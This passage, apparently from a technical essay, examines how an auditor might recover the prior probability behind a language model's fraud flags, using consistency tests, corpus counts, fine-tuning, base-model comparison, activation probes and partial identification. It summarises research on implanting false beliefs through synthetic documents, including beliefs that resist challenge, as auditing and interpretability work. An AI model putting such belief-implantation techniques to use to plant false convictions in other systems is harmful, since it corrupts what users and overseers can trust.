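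The researchers also tested whether a recovered prior could predict new answers. GPT-4 judged from counts of DNA fragments how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off, and they compared its answers with the predictions of Bayesian models that used different priors. When the protein switched the gene on, predictions from the recovered prior correlated at 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.85 for a prior that treats all strengths as equally likely. When the protein switched the gene off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the recovered prior had a slightly larger typical error (0.27 compared with 0.26). These results only weakly support the claim that the chains found the prior GPT-4 was using.

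They then asked about events that GPT-4 tended to avoid predicting directly, and obtained median dates of 2042 for superhuman AI and 2050 for a colony on Mars. In each prompt, they gave the model a year for an earlier milestone, such as human-level AI, drawn uniformly at random from the years between 2024 and the model's last answer. A man met at random is plausibly equally likely to be any age up to his lifespan, but there is less reason to think that GPT-4 assigns equal probability to every year before superhuman AI as the date of human-level AI. If it doesn't, the chain may not converge to its prior.

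### How departures from Bayes' rule affect the chain

Zhu and Griffiths's stated key assumption is that the model approximates a Bayesian who answers according to its posterior. The table gives the share of "fraudulent" guesses the fraud chain would settle on for several kinds of model, all with a prior of 30%. These shares are calculated, not experimental results.

| How the model guesses | Share of "fraudulent" guesses when the chain settles |
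|---|---|
| Draws guesses from the correct posterior | 30% |
| Gives the evidence 0.48 of its proper weight in log odds | 28% |
| Gives the prior half its proper weight in log odds | 40% |
| Believes the alarm rates are 90% and 10% | 35% |
| Always gives the more probable answer | 50% |
| Doubles the odds of "fraudulent" because it considers missed frauds worse | 46% |

Discounting the evidence has little effect on the chain's result. A slope of 0.48, the largest that Imran and colleagues tabulated, changes it by only two points. Discounting the prior does more harm, and the half weight in the table is within the range that Kawada and Kellis measured.

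A model that always gives the more probable answer guesses "fraudulent" after every alarm and "honest" otherwise, so the alarm rates alone determine where the chain settles. Newer models that reason before answering may be more likely to do this than GPT-4 was, because a model that calculates a posterior of 63% has good reason to answer "fraudulent" every time. The auditor could instead ask the model for the probability of fraud and randomly draw "fraudulent" with that probability, but the method would then depend on an elicited belief.

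Changing the alarm rates exposes this problem. If the check raised an alarm for 80% of fraudulent payments and 10% of honest ones, the chain would still settle at 30% for a model that draws from its posterior, but would move from 50% to 33% for one that always gives the more probable answer. The same test can't detect a model that doubles the odds of "fraudulent", because its guesses are the same as those of a Bayesian with a prior of 46%, and the chain settles at 46% whatever the alarm rates. Iterated learning therefore recovers the prior only if payoffs don't affect the guesses.

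A *martingale test* checks the updating itself, using the rule mentioned earlier that a Bayesian's present forecast equals the average of its expected later ones. The model with a prior of 30% expects an alarm 38% of the time, and its two posteriors satisfy the rule:

$$0.38\times0.632+0.62\times0.097=0.30$$

An auditor can run this test by prompting the model for the probability of fraud before the check, the probability of an alarm, and the probability of fraud after each result. Suppose the model answers 30%, 50%, and then 63% after an alarm and 10% after no alarm. The last two forecasts average 36.5% rather than the original 30%, so the model fails the test. Its answers also imply different priors, 30% from the posterior after an alarm and 50% from the expected alarm rate.

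Language models often fail such tests, as the synthetic and medical experiments described earlier showed. The reasoning models that Filbry and colleagues tested did better at updating, but the prompts stated the prior and every likelihood. An auditor needs the model to update just as well from a prior that the prompt doesn't state, so the test has to use the bank's own prompts and payments.

As with the tests in the last section, a model can pass this one while acting on a belief other than the one it states. Suppose it gives a prior of 5%, a 23% chance of an alarm, and posteriors of 17% after an alarm and 1.3% without one. These answers satisfy the rule, but the model that flagged the customer's payment could have given all four and still acted as though its prior were 20%.

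## Using pretraining data, the base model and activations

The methods so far use only the text that the bank's model receives and produces. Some auditors have more information. The developer may have published the training text or kept the *base model*, which is the model after pretraining and before later tuning. The auditor may also be able to read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a payment.

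### Counting statements in the training text

If the pretraining corpus is open, an auditor can search it for text about a subject. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) does this for simple facts that link two entities. The researchers counted the sentences that contained both entities, trained several models on the same corpus, and compared the models' answers with the counts. This method ignores how a sentence relates the two entities, so in the bank's case it would give the same weight to "police found stolen cards at the shop" and "police found no stolen cards at the shop".

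*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) uses corpus frequencies as proxies for the probabilities a model acquires in pretraining. It explains some false answers as cases where the model follows a frequent association even though the prompt favours a rarer one. An auditor using this approach might find 300 passages about card payments to electronics shops abroad, 100 of which describe fraud, and conclude that the model's prior probability of fraud for such payments is 33%.

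That conclusion could be far off because people tend to write about stolen cards more than ordinary purchases. *Shades of Zero* (2025) describes the general problem, which researchers call *reporting bias*. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, but people are 500 times as likely to write about a fraudulent payment as an honest one, about a third of the payments they write about will be fraudulent.

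The auditor is looking for the model's belief, not the true fraud rate, so reporting bias matters only if the model corrects for it. Models seem to do this to some extent. *Shades of Zero* finds that language models reliably distinguish probable events from improbable ones. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, notes that "yellow banana" is a rarer phrase than "green banana", yet these models cope well with colours because they can combine what they learned separately about "yellow" and "banana". A model may similarly have learned that payments in crime reports differ from payments in a bank's records. The 33% would then be its fraud rate for crime reports, while the logged prompt may look more like a bank record.

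Even equal counts don't guarantee equal probabilities. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), researchers trained small models on mathematical text in which each problem appeared exactly twice, once with a correct solution and once with a corrupted one. A model that matched frequencies would favour the correct solution 50% of the time. A model with 86 million parameters favoured it 59% of the time when the errors were random, while models with 3.5 to 26 million parameters did no better than chance. The counts were the same for every model, so the difference came from what each could learn from the text. The title attributes the preference to compression, presumably because correct solutions follow a single rule, unlike random errors.

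Researchers have found a real but loose link between training-data counts and answers in larger models. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) studies biased answers about colour in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The odds of a biased answer rose by a factor of 5.7 to 9.3 for each standard deviation increase in the gap in training frequency. But the gap predicted individual cases poorly. Given one biased and one unbiased answer, choosing the one with the larger gap identified the biased answer only 58% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

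*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) ranked news sources by how strongly models favoured them, then counted the documents that contained both a source's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". It found no match between the rankings and the counts. The models' developers had not released their training data, so the researchers searched other large collections that probably overlap with it. The result may therefore reflect the wrong corpus, the wrong phrase or a real lack of connection.

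Counting passages also gives a government report and an anonymous post equal weight. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting documents in the prompt and found that the models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. It is less clear that sources matter in training. When Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model on documents supporting a false claim, it made no difference whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken the training's effect on some tests. An auditor therefore can't simply weight each passage by how trustworthy it looks.

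Finally, later training may make a model's output differ from its pretraining data. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) compared scientific abstracts written by ChatGPT with older scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia. Words such as "delve" were far more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in any of the human text, so their frequency in the pretraining data probably doesn't explain why ChatGPT uses them so often. If later training is the cause, it could also change how often the bank's model writes "fraudulent".

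### Adding documents and comparing two checkpoints

Instead of interpreting a corpus that somebody else assembled, an auditor with a copy of the model can change its training and measure the effect. Suppose the auditor trains the copy further on documents that describe fraud at foreign electronics shops as common, then finds the switch point of both versions (or *checkpoints*). Since the switch point is the cost ratio *c* divided by the prior odds, an unchanged cost ratio cancels:

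$$\frac{L^{*}_{\text{before}}}{L^{*}_{\text{after}}}=\frac{\text{prior odds after}}{\text{prior odds before}}$$

If the switch point falls from 4 to 2, the prior odds have doubled. All three models in the earlier table switch at 4 and would show this drop.

| Prior before the new documents | Cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed fraud | Prior after the new documents |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4/19 | 9.5% |
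| 20% | 1 | 33% |
| 50% | 4 | 67% |

The auditor now knows how far the belief moved but not where it started. To find the starting point, the auditor would have to train the copy to hold a known probability. For example, if the documents all implied that 5% of such payments are fraudulent, and the copy adopted that rate and switched at 19, its cost ratio would be 1 and the original prior would be 20%. This method supplies a probability through training instead of in the prompt, and it works only if the model adopts the figure exactly.

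Researchers call such training synthetic-document fine-tuning and have mostly used it to install claims. Slocum and colleagues began with a description of a world in which a false claim is true, such as the claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. They then had a language model write 40,000 varied documents set in that world, including textbook passages and news articles, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on a mix of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

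The researchers tested 24 false claims that they had implanted in models through training. They asked the models to do related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and to estimate quantities that depended only indirectly on the claim. They also told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Most of the claims survived. When the researchers put the same claims in a system prompt instead, the models used them in their work but often gave them up when challenged.

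Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. So a belief that the bank's auditor measures through one kind of question might not be the belief behind a flag.

Slocum and colleagues found that the model's beliefs before training also predicted how well the training worked. The probability that the untrained model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions accounted for about 60% of the variation in success on most tests. Its plausibility ratings from 1 to 10 were a weaker predictor. The model usually began to believe the claims after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and the least plausible claims needed the most. The amount of training needed to instill a claim is therefore a rough measure of how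 strongly the model disbelieved it, which might let an auditor rank several priors. An auditor can't convert this measure into a probability, because nobody knows the likelihood ratio of one training document.

The switch-point calculation assumes that training changes only the belief in question. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that it can change many other beliefs too. They trained models on documents describing an AI system with a hidden habit, such as promoting itself, and then asked whether unrelated things were real. The probability Qwen3-14B gave to the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, being real rose from 3% before training to 53% afterwards, which multiplied the odds by about 36. For Harry Potter, the probability rose from 1% to 55%. If an auditor sees a model's odds of fraud double after training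 on fraud documents, the model might have become more credulous about everything.

The same training also made the models' preferences less decisive. Nutter and colleagues asked the models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 items and scored their decisiveness from 0 (every choice is a coin toss) to 100 (every choice is certain). Decisiveness fell from 65 to 33 for Qwen3-14B and from 85 to 42 for Llama 3.3 70B. These drops make it hard to assume that payoffs were unchanged, although they don't show that the ratio of two particular costs changed. Less decisive choices would also make the switch point less sharp.

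The researchers reduced the damage by *grafting*, which meant training the base model on the documents, recording how its weights changed, and adding those changes to the tuned model. With grafting, the estimated probability that the Tyrell Corporation is real was 18% instead of 53%, and the two models' decisiveness scores were 45 and 73. In a separate test, grafting installed five false claims slightly less strongly than ordinary training did (82 against 93 on their scale) but avoided 85% of the loss in decisiveness.

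The auditor could correct for general effects by training a second copy of the model on the same number of documents about a subject unrelated to payments. If the fraud documents lower the switch point from 4 to 2 and the unrelated documents lower it from 4 to 3.2, the content about fraud accounts for a factor of 1.6. This correction would not remove any effect of the fraud documents on payoffs. A model trained on thousands of stories about ruined victims may treat a missed fraud as worse, which also lowers the switch point.

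An auditor may be able to vary a model's belief without a new training run each time. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact placed in a marked part of the prompt before each document. The researchers then put facts the model had never seen in that part of the prompt and measured how often its responses acted on the fact without mentioning where it came from. The original model did this in 9% of responses, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. An auditor could use such a model to compare two beliefs under the same weights, so that training couldn't account for a difference between them. But it would be a different model from the one that flagged the customer.

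### Comparing the tuned model with its base model

Developers usually tune a base model before deployment, often by reinforcement learning. If they also penalise departures from the base model, theory gives an exact relation between the model's outputs before and after tuning.

Write *p*(*y*) for the probability that the base model gives output *y*, and *r*(*y*) for that output's reward. The developers look for new output probabilities *q* that maximise

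$$J(q)=\sum_y q(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The second sum is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far *q* has moved from *p*, and *β* sets the price of moving. To find the best *q*, define

$$p^{*}(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives *r*(*y*) = *β* log(*p*\*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)) + *β* log *Z*, and substituting this into *J* gives

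$$J(q)=\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p^{*}(y)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on *q*. The remaining sum is the divergence of *q* from *p*\*, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so the best choice is *q* = *p*\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof. Korbak and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the result has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the exponential of the reward in place of the likelihood.

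For two outputs, *Z* cancels and the relation is simplest in odds:

$$\frac{p^{*}(\text{flag})}{p^{*}(\text{pass})}=\frac{p(\text{flag})}{p(\text{pass})}\times e^{[r(\text{flag})-r(\text{pass})]/\beta}$$

Suppose the tuned model flags a certain payment with a probability of 50%, or odds of 1. If the base model flags it with a probability of 20%, or odds of 1/4, tuning multiplied the odds by 4. But the same 50% could come from a base probability of 5% and a factor of 19, or from a base probability of 80% and a factor of 1/4. The auditor can tell these cases apart by measuring the base model's probability once, but not by sampling the tuned model, however many times they do it.

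The factor of 4 may contain beliefs as well as payoffs, so the base odds may not capture everything the model believes about a payment. This is because graders who know the outcome of each payment reward decisions that turned out well. Suppose they give 1 point for a correct decision, and 60% of the training payments that looked like this one were fraudulent. Flagging then earns 0.2 points more than passing on average. Now suppose that only 40% were fraudulent, but the graders gave 2 points for catching a fraud and 1 for passing an honest payment. Flagging earns 0.8 points on average and passing earns 0.6, so the advantage is again 0.2. With *β* at 0.144, that advantage multiplies the odds by 4 in both cases, although the model learned in the first that such payments are usually fraudulent and in the second that missing a fraud is worse than a false alarm.

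The formula also describes a fully optimised model, which real training may not produce. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in practice an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. If training stops early, an auditor can still measure the factor but can't equate it with the exponential of the reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that if the developers set *β* to zero, the objective makes no reference to the base model. The *p* in the formula is the model that reinforcement learning started from, which developers have often already tuned on example answers. In that case, comparing the final model with the base model shows the combined effect of both kinds of training.

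### Why the base model's output is not its belief

Even a perfect reconstruction of the base model's probabilities would give the auditor only the probability that the model writes "flag". That probability reflects how often people wrote "flag" in similar text, and people's decisions depend on their own payoffs.

Suppose the training text contains the work of analysts who flag any payment with a fraud probability above 10%. One payment in five looks suspicious to them and has a 15% chance of being fraudulent, while the others have a 1% chance. The analysts flag only the suspicious payments, so a base model that can't tell which ones these are will write "flag" with a probability of 20%, even though the overall probability of fraud is 3.8%. The scripted player in the locked-chest games chooses each action with about the probability it assigns to that action being right, but few bank analysts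 do this.

The auditor could ask the base model to complete "The investigation found that the payment was" and compare the probabilities of "fraudulent" and "legitimate". This avoids the analysts' threshold. However, banks investigate payments that already look suspicious, so the mention of an investigation is evidence of fraud, and the model's answer would be a posterior given that evidence.

Word frequency also affects these comparisons. Liu and colleagues measured an exponent that sets how strongly token frequencies affect a prediction. This exponent is lower in reasoning models than in the base models they came from. If "pass" is ten times as common as "flag" and tuning lowers the exponent from 0.3 to 0.1, the odds of "flag" rise by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6, even if the payoffs and the model's beliefs about payments stay the same.

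An auditor with access to the weights can measure this effect. Liu and colleagues estimated token frequencies from a large public collection of text. They then found the corresponding direction by fitting the logarithms of those frequencies to the matrix that turns the model's internal state into token scores. The model's state along that direction gives the exponent for a given prompt, which the auditor can use to divide the token frequencies out of the odds. The remaining odds reflect the effect of the context on the choice of word, which still includes both the probability of fraud and the payoffs.

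### Reading beliefs from activations

A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes between receiving a text and producing an output. If the model calculates a probability of fraud before deciding, the activations might contain that number before payoffs affect it. Researchers look for such quantities by training a *probe*, a simple formula (often a weighted sum), to predict a known quantity from the activations.

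In work from October 2026, Tsvilodub and colleagues used probes to look for each part of Bayes' rule. In their task, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user whose preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price are unknown. After each of five rounds, the assistant learns which flight the user preferred. Because the researchers defined the possible preferences and how those preferences determine the user's choice, they could calculate the correct beliefs after every round.

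One version of Gemma-2 9B was trained to imitate the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant, including its early mistakes. Another was trained on the flights that users actually preferred. The first version matched the Bayesian assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, and the second did so 69% of the time.

The researchers then trained probes to recover the correct beliefs after four rounds (the prior for the last round) and after five (the posterior). For the likelihood, they used the size of the change in belief from one round to the next. All three became readable in the middle layers of both models, and the probes were more accurate on the Bayes-trained one. Their estimates for that model diverged from the correct beliefs by an average of 0.25 for the prior and 0.35 for the posterior, compared with 0.40 and 0.45 for the other model. The probes could recover almost none of this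 information from the original model, which had neither kind of training.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also tried to change the belief. For each flight feature, they averaged the activations from 500 conversations that strongly implied a liking or dislike for it. They blended this average into the activations of a new conversation and checked whether the recommendation changed when the new belief implied a different one and otherwise stayed the same. The Bayes-trained model responded correctly 77% of the time, and the other model 52%, close to chance. A random edit of the same size had almost no effect.

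The edits had to cover 33 tokens and eight layers, because changing a single position had no effect. In the upper layers, probes could still decode the belief, but editing it there no longer changed the recommendation. An auditor who found a fraud probability in the bank model's upper layers would therefore need to test whether editing it changes the flag before attributing the flag to it.

Another of their tests comes closest to separating belief from payoff. They used probes to read each model's beliefs, then calculated the best recommendation given those beliefs and the known utilities. For the Bayes-trained model, the calculated recommendations agreed with the exact assistant 86% of the time, barely more than the model's own 84%, so the model used its beliefs almost as well as it could. For the other model, the calculation raised agreement from 69% to 78%, so that model contained information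 about the user that its recommendations didn't reflect. Giving this model the Bayes-trained model's beliefs raised its score on the editing test from 52% to 61%, while the opposite swap lowered the Bayes-trained model's score from 77% to 61%.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (September 2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues tested six open language models that had no special training. They fed the language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 *hidden Markov models*, simple random processes that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. An observer who knows the process can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each hidden state from the symbols so far. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters, then levelled off.

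Probes then recovered the correct probabilities of the hidden states with an *R*² of 0.83 to 0.99 at the best layer, where 1 is a perfect fit. When the researchers shuffled the probabilities among positions, the probes failed. In some of the processes, different beliefs about the hidden state can lead to the same next-letter prediction, so a single prediction doesn't determine the belief. In two of the three families of such processes, the activations contained more information about the belief than the correct next-letter probabilities did.

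Interventions supported the probe results in this study too. When Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief at the last ten positions, the model's prediction moved towards the one implied by the new belief, and in some cases was about as accurate as the unedited model's predictions. Inserting an unrelated belief did not produce that shift. The researchers caution that the edit also changes the model's internal prediction of the next letter, which might explain the shift even if the model doesn't use the belief.

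### The missing labels for ordinary facts

In both studies, the researchers wrote the process that generated the data, so they knew what the model ought to believe at every step, and they trained the probes on those beliefs. For a card payment, the auditor has no known process for working out what a model with this training should believe about fraud, and so has no correct beliefs to train a probe on. The "prior" in the flight task also comes from four earlier rounds in the same conversation rather than from pretraining.

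The auditor could use outcomes instead, and train a probe to predict which past payments were fraudulent. Such a probe estimates how probable fraud is given the activations, *within the auditor's sample*. In odds form, with *h* for the activations,

$$\text{probe's odds}=\text{odds of fraud in the sample}\times\frac{P(h\mid \text{fraud})}{P(h\mid \text{honest})}$$

The sample's fraud rate has replaced the model's prior. If the activations for the disputed payment are 8 times as probable with fraud as without it, the probe gives 89% when half the sample is fraudulent, 67% when a fifth is, and 30% when a twentieth is. These are the posteriors of the three rival models in the earlier table, so the auditor would have chosen between the models by deciding how many frauds to include. Training the probe on the model's stated probabilities would avoid this, but the probe would then reproduce the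 level of those probabilities.

A third option is to train a probe on undisputed facts and apply it to the fact in question. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to separate true from false general-knowledge statements and applied it to their implanted claims. It mostly classified the false claims as true and the original facts as false, as one would expect if the model believed the false claims. But it did the same when the false claims were only in the system prompt, and the models abandoned those claims under pressure. A stricter probe, also trained on implanted claims, could still tell most implanted falsehoods from truths and failed only on the most plausible ones.

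Such probes are better at ranking statements than at measuring probability. Nutter and colleagues applied one to statements that real and made-up things exist, and compared its output with the probability the model gave to the word "real" when asked. For the untrained Qwen3-14B, the average gap between real and made-up things was 87 percentage points by the model's answers and 30 points by the probe. Both methods ranked real things above made-up ones, but an auditor who needed to know whether a belief was above 50% could reach different conclusions depending on the method.

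A probe can report the wrong level of confidence even when its training labels are correct. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained their probes on users who always chose consistently, then tested them on users who sometimes chose at random, and the probes reported beliefs that were much too confident. Raising the reported probabilities to a power of about 0.2 and rescaling them reduced the Bayes-trained model's average divergence from 0.58 to 0.06 in the noisiest test. For a question with two answers, the same correction would change a reported probability of 97% to 67%. The researchers could find this correction because they knew the correct beliefs.

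*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* uses a method that needs no labelled beliefs. It translates activations from the middle of the network into words and measures how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appear while the model answers. These words appeared strongly when the original model had a false fact in its prompt, and hardly at all in the model trained to accept such facts. An auditor could use this to check whether the bank's model rejected the police bulletin while reading it. But the measurement doesn't convert into a probability, so it couldn't distinguish a 30% belief in fraud from a 67% one.

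Editing activations would not give the auditor the level either. If an edit with the same effect as a document with a likelihood ratio of 4 is just enough to make the model flag a payment, the auditor has only found the switch point again. To find the level, the auditor would have to set the belief to a known value, as Tsvilodub and colleagues could with their flights, which again requires activations whose corresponding belief is already known.

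## Reporting a range when the prior stays unknown

When an auditor cannot set the bank model's belief to a known value, measure its costs, or trust the probability it states, the log can still exclude some priors if the auditor assumes limits on the costs. Econometricians call this *partial identification*. The data and assumptions narrow a quantity to an *identified set*, which is smaller than the full range of possibilities but contains more than one value.

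Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains the idea with missing data. Suppose the bank has established the truth about 80% of a sample of payments, and a quarter of those were fraudulent. The fraud rate in the sample is then between 20%, if none of the other payments were fraudulent, and 40%, if all of them were. A larger sample would locate these two ends more precisely, but they would stay 20 points apart. Researchers often assume that the missing cases resemble the known ones, which would give 25% here. Manski argues that this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment.

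Many researchers dislike ranges. The statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a worst-case calculation for surveys with missing answers in 1954, but Cochran later wrote that the resulting errors were too large to be useful. Manski replies that a wide range shows how much of a precise answer would have come from the assumptions. He calls giving the precise answer anyway "incredible certitude". One form of it is two contradictory predictions, each stated as if it were certain. For example, two auditors of the bank's model might assume priors of 5% and 50%. After a document with a likelihood ratio of 8, one would report that the model gave fraud a probability of 30%, and the other would report 89%.

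Manski had earlier criticised economists for assuming beliefs they had not measured (*Measuring Expectations*, 2004). His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that proposers value fairness. Manski considers six types of proposer, one for each combination of two utility functions and three beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six offer half, including two who care only about their own money.

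Manski's remedy is to ask people for probabilities. He cites the economist Thomas Juster, who found in 1966 that consumers' stated probabilities of buying something predicted their purchases better than a yes or no did. Juster reasoned that "yes" means only that the probability is high enough to make "yes" the better answer. The word "flag" in the bank's log has the same limitation. Manski suggests asking people for a range if they can't settle on one number. An auditor could ask a model for a range too, but would still have to assume that the model acted on a belief within it.

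### Calculating the range

The auditor first writes down limits for the cost ratio *c* (the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a missed fraud) and for the likelihood ratio of each document. The auditor then finds every prior that would have produced the logged decisions. A flag at a likelihood ratio of *L* means the prior odds are at least *c*/*L*, and a pass means they are at most *c*/*L*. Finally, the auditor updates each remaining prior on the document that led to the complaint.

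Suppose the model passed a payment with a likelihood ratio of 2 and flagged the disputed one, which had a ratio of 8. Then

$$\frac{c}{8}\le\text{prior odds}\le\frac{c}{2},\qquad c\le\text{posterior odds}\le 4c$$

where the posterior is for the disputed payment. If the two errors are equally bad, *c* is 1, so the prior is between 11% and 33% and the posterior is between 50% and 80%. If the auditor can say only that neither error is more than twice as bad as the other, *c* could be anywhere from 1/2 to 2. The prior is then between 6% and 50%, and the posterior is between 33% and 89%.

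Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, recommends starting with what the data show alone and reporting how each added assumption changes the set. For the disputed payment, the report would look like this:

| Assumptions | Prior probability of fraud | Posterior for the disputed payment |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on the cost ratio | Anything between 0 and 100% | Anything between 0 and 100% |
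| Cost ratio between 1/2 and 2, each likelihood ratio known to within a factor of 1.5 | 4% to 60% | 33% to 95% |
| Cost ratio between 1/2 and 2, likelihood ratios known exactly | 6% to 50% | 33% to 89% |
| Equal costs, likelihood ratios known exactly | 11% to 33% | 50% to 80% |

A reader can choose the row whose assumptions seem believable. The narrowest range depends on the strongest assumptions, and under Manski's "law of decreasing credibility," stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

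The two ends of the posterior range depend on different assumptions. The lower end is the model's threshold for flagging, since a model that flags a payment must have a posterior above that threshold. It depends only on the lowest cost ratio the auditor allows, so it stays at 33% even when the likelihood ratios are uncertain. The upper end depends on the highest cost ratio and on the passed payment. If the model's posterior for the disputed payment had been above 89%, its posterior for the passed payment would have been above 67%, and the model would have flagged that one too.

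An auditor who combines the extremes carelessly will get a range that is too wide. In the second row, combining the lowest prior, 4%, with the lowest likelihood ratio for the disputed document, 5.3, gives a posterior of 18%. But a model with that posterior would have passed the payment, because its threshold is at least 33%. Molinari calls a range that includes such impossible values an *outer region*, and the exact set of possible values the *sharp identification region*. An outer region is often easier to calculate and may be enough to answer the question. For example, the careless range would be enough if the auditor only had to show that the model gave fraud a probability of at least 10%.

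If both likelihood ratios are wrong by the same factor, the range for the prior shifts but the range for the posterior doesn't, because the posterior range depends only on how many times stronger the second document is than the first. If the model underreacts to evidence, the posterior range narrows. With a slope of 0.48, the highest in the experiments on Bayesian updating described earlier, ratios of 2 and 8 would act like ratios of 1.4 and 2.7. With equal costs, the prior would then be between 27% and 42% and the posterior between 50% and 66%.

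More log entries can remove the uncertainty about the switch point but not the uncertainty about the costs. If thousands of further decisions showed that the model switches at a ratio of exactly 4, a cost ratio between 1/2 and 2 would still put the prior between 11% and 33% and the posterior for the disputed payment between 50% and 80%. These are the same ranges that two entries gave with equal costs.

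Sometimes no prior fits the logged decisions. If the model flagged a payment with a likelihood ratio of 3 and passed one with a ratio of 20, its prior odds would have to be at least *c*/3 and at most *c*/20, which is impossible for any cost ratio *c*. The auditor would have to conclude that the likelihood ratios are wrong, that the two decisions had different priors or costs behind them, or that the model's answers are partly random. Running each prompt many times and recording the more common answer would reduce the effect of randomness. The log can't be used to test the assumed limits on the cost ratio, which matter most for the range, because rescaling the prior odds compensates for any value of *c*.

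An auditor who has to enter a single number on a form can use the *minimax-regret* criterion, which Manski recommends for decisions under this kind of uncertainty. It selects the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. If the shortfall is the distance from the true probability, the best entry for a range of 33% to 89% is the midpoint, 61%, which is at most 28 points off. The auditor should still report the range, since 61% is no more likely than the other values.

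### Posteriors consistent with how often the model flags

Some logs record how often a model flagged payments but not the documents it read. *Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of data. In one example, an analyst can count a judge's bail decisions but doesn't know what the judge knew about each defendant or which defendants would reoffend. Given the judge's utility function, the paper finds every prior that could have led to the observed frequencies under some source of information.

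For two states and two actions the calculation is short. Suppose the bank's model flags a share *ν* of payments and its threshold is *t*. Its posterior is between *t* and 1 for each flagged payment and between 0 and *t* for each of the others, so

$$\nu t\le\text{average posterior}\le \nu+(1-\nu)t$$

If the model flags 30% of payments and has a threshold of 50%, its average posterior is between 15% and 65%. If the threshold could be anywhere from 33% to 67%, the range is 10% to 77%. Doval and colleagues don't pursue the case where the analyst knows neither the prior nor the utility, because any choices would then fit a model that is indifferent between flagging and passing every payment.

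In their theory, the average posterior equals the prior. As with Lu's method, this holds for a real log only if documents arrive as often as the model's prior implies. An auditor can therefore treat the result as a range for the model's average belief about the logged payments, but not for its prior.

Showing the model the same payments with two sets of costs narrows the range. Suppose it flags 30% of the payments when the costs imply a threshold of 50%, and flags those and another 20% of the payments when the costs imply a threshold of 20%. The first group has posteriors between 50% and 100%, the second between 20% and 50%, and the rest between 0 and 20%. The average posterior is therefore between 19% and 50%. As Doval and colleagues point out in a similar example, someone with the same information in both cases would never take the more demanding action only when it is less attractive.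 If the bank's model flagged a payment at the 50% threshold but passed it at the 20% threshold, the auditor would know that either it had not adopted the stated costs or its belief had changed.

Even a known prior and threshold don't determine the posteriors behind the flags. Suppose the model's average posterior is 30%, its threshold is 50% and it flags 30% of payments. It might be certain that every flagged payment is fraudulent and every other payment is honest. It might also have a posterior of 60% for each flagged payment and 17% for each of the rest. Doval and colleagues prove a general condition for a set of posteriors to fit the observed choices. For any group of actions, a person must choose from that group at least as often as her beliefs make only actions in that group best. For example, the bank's model could not have had a posterior of 60% for 40% of its payments, because it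 would then have flagged at least 40% of them.

A log with recorded documents is more restrictive, because a single prior determines every posterior. With equal costs and the two payments from the first calculation, the ends of the range are as follows:

| Prior | Posterior for the passed payment (ratio 2) | Posterior for the flagged payment (ratio 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 20% | 50% |
| 33% | 50% | 80% |

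The posteriors rise together, so the model can't have given 20% to the first payment and 80% to the second. An auditor who reports the two ranges separately should explain this, or a reader may combine the low end of one with the high end of the other.

### When the prior matters little

Strong evidence can make a wide range of priors acceptable. Take priors from 5% to 50%.

| Likelihood ratio | Posterior from a prior of 5% | Posterior from a prior of 50% |
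|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 98.1% | 99.9% |

The odds in the last column are 19 times those in the middle column in both rows. At a ratio of 1,000, whether this difference matters depends on what the bank wants to know. For every prior in the range, the model considered fraud more likely than not. But if the bank's rules allow the model to report a customer to the police only when its probability of fraud is above 99%, whether it was allowed to do so depends on the prior. Among 10,000 such payments, the model's probabilities imply about 190 honest ones with the lower prior and 10 with the higher.

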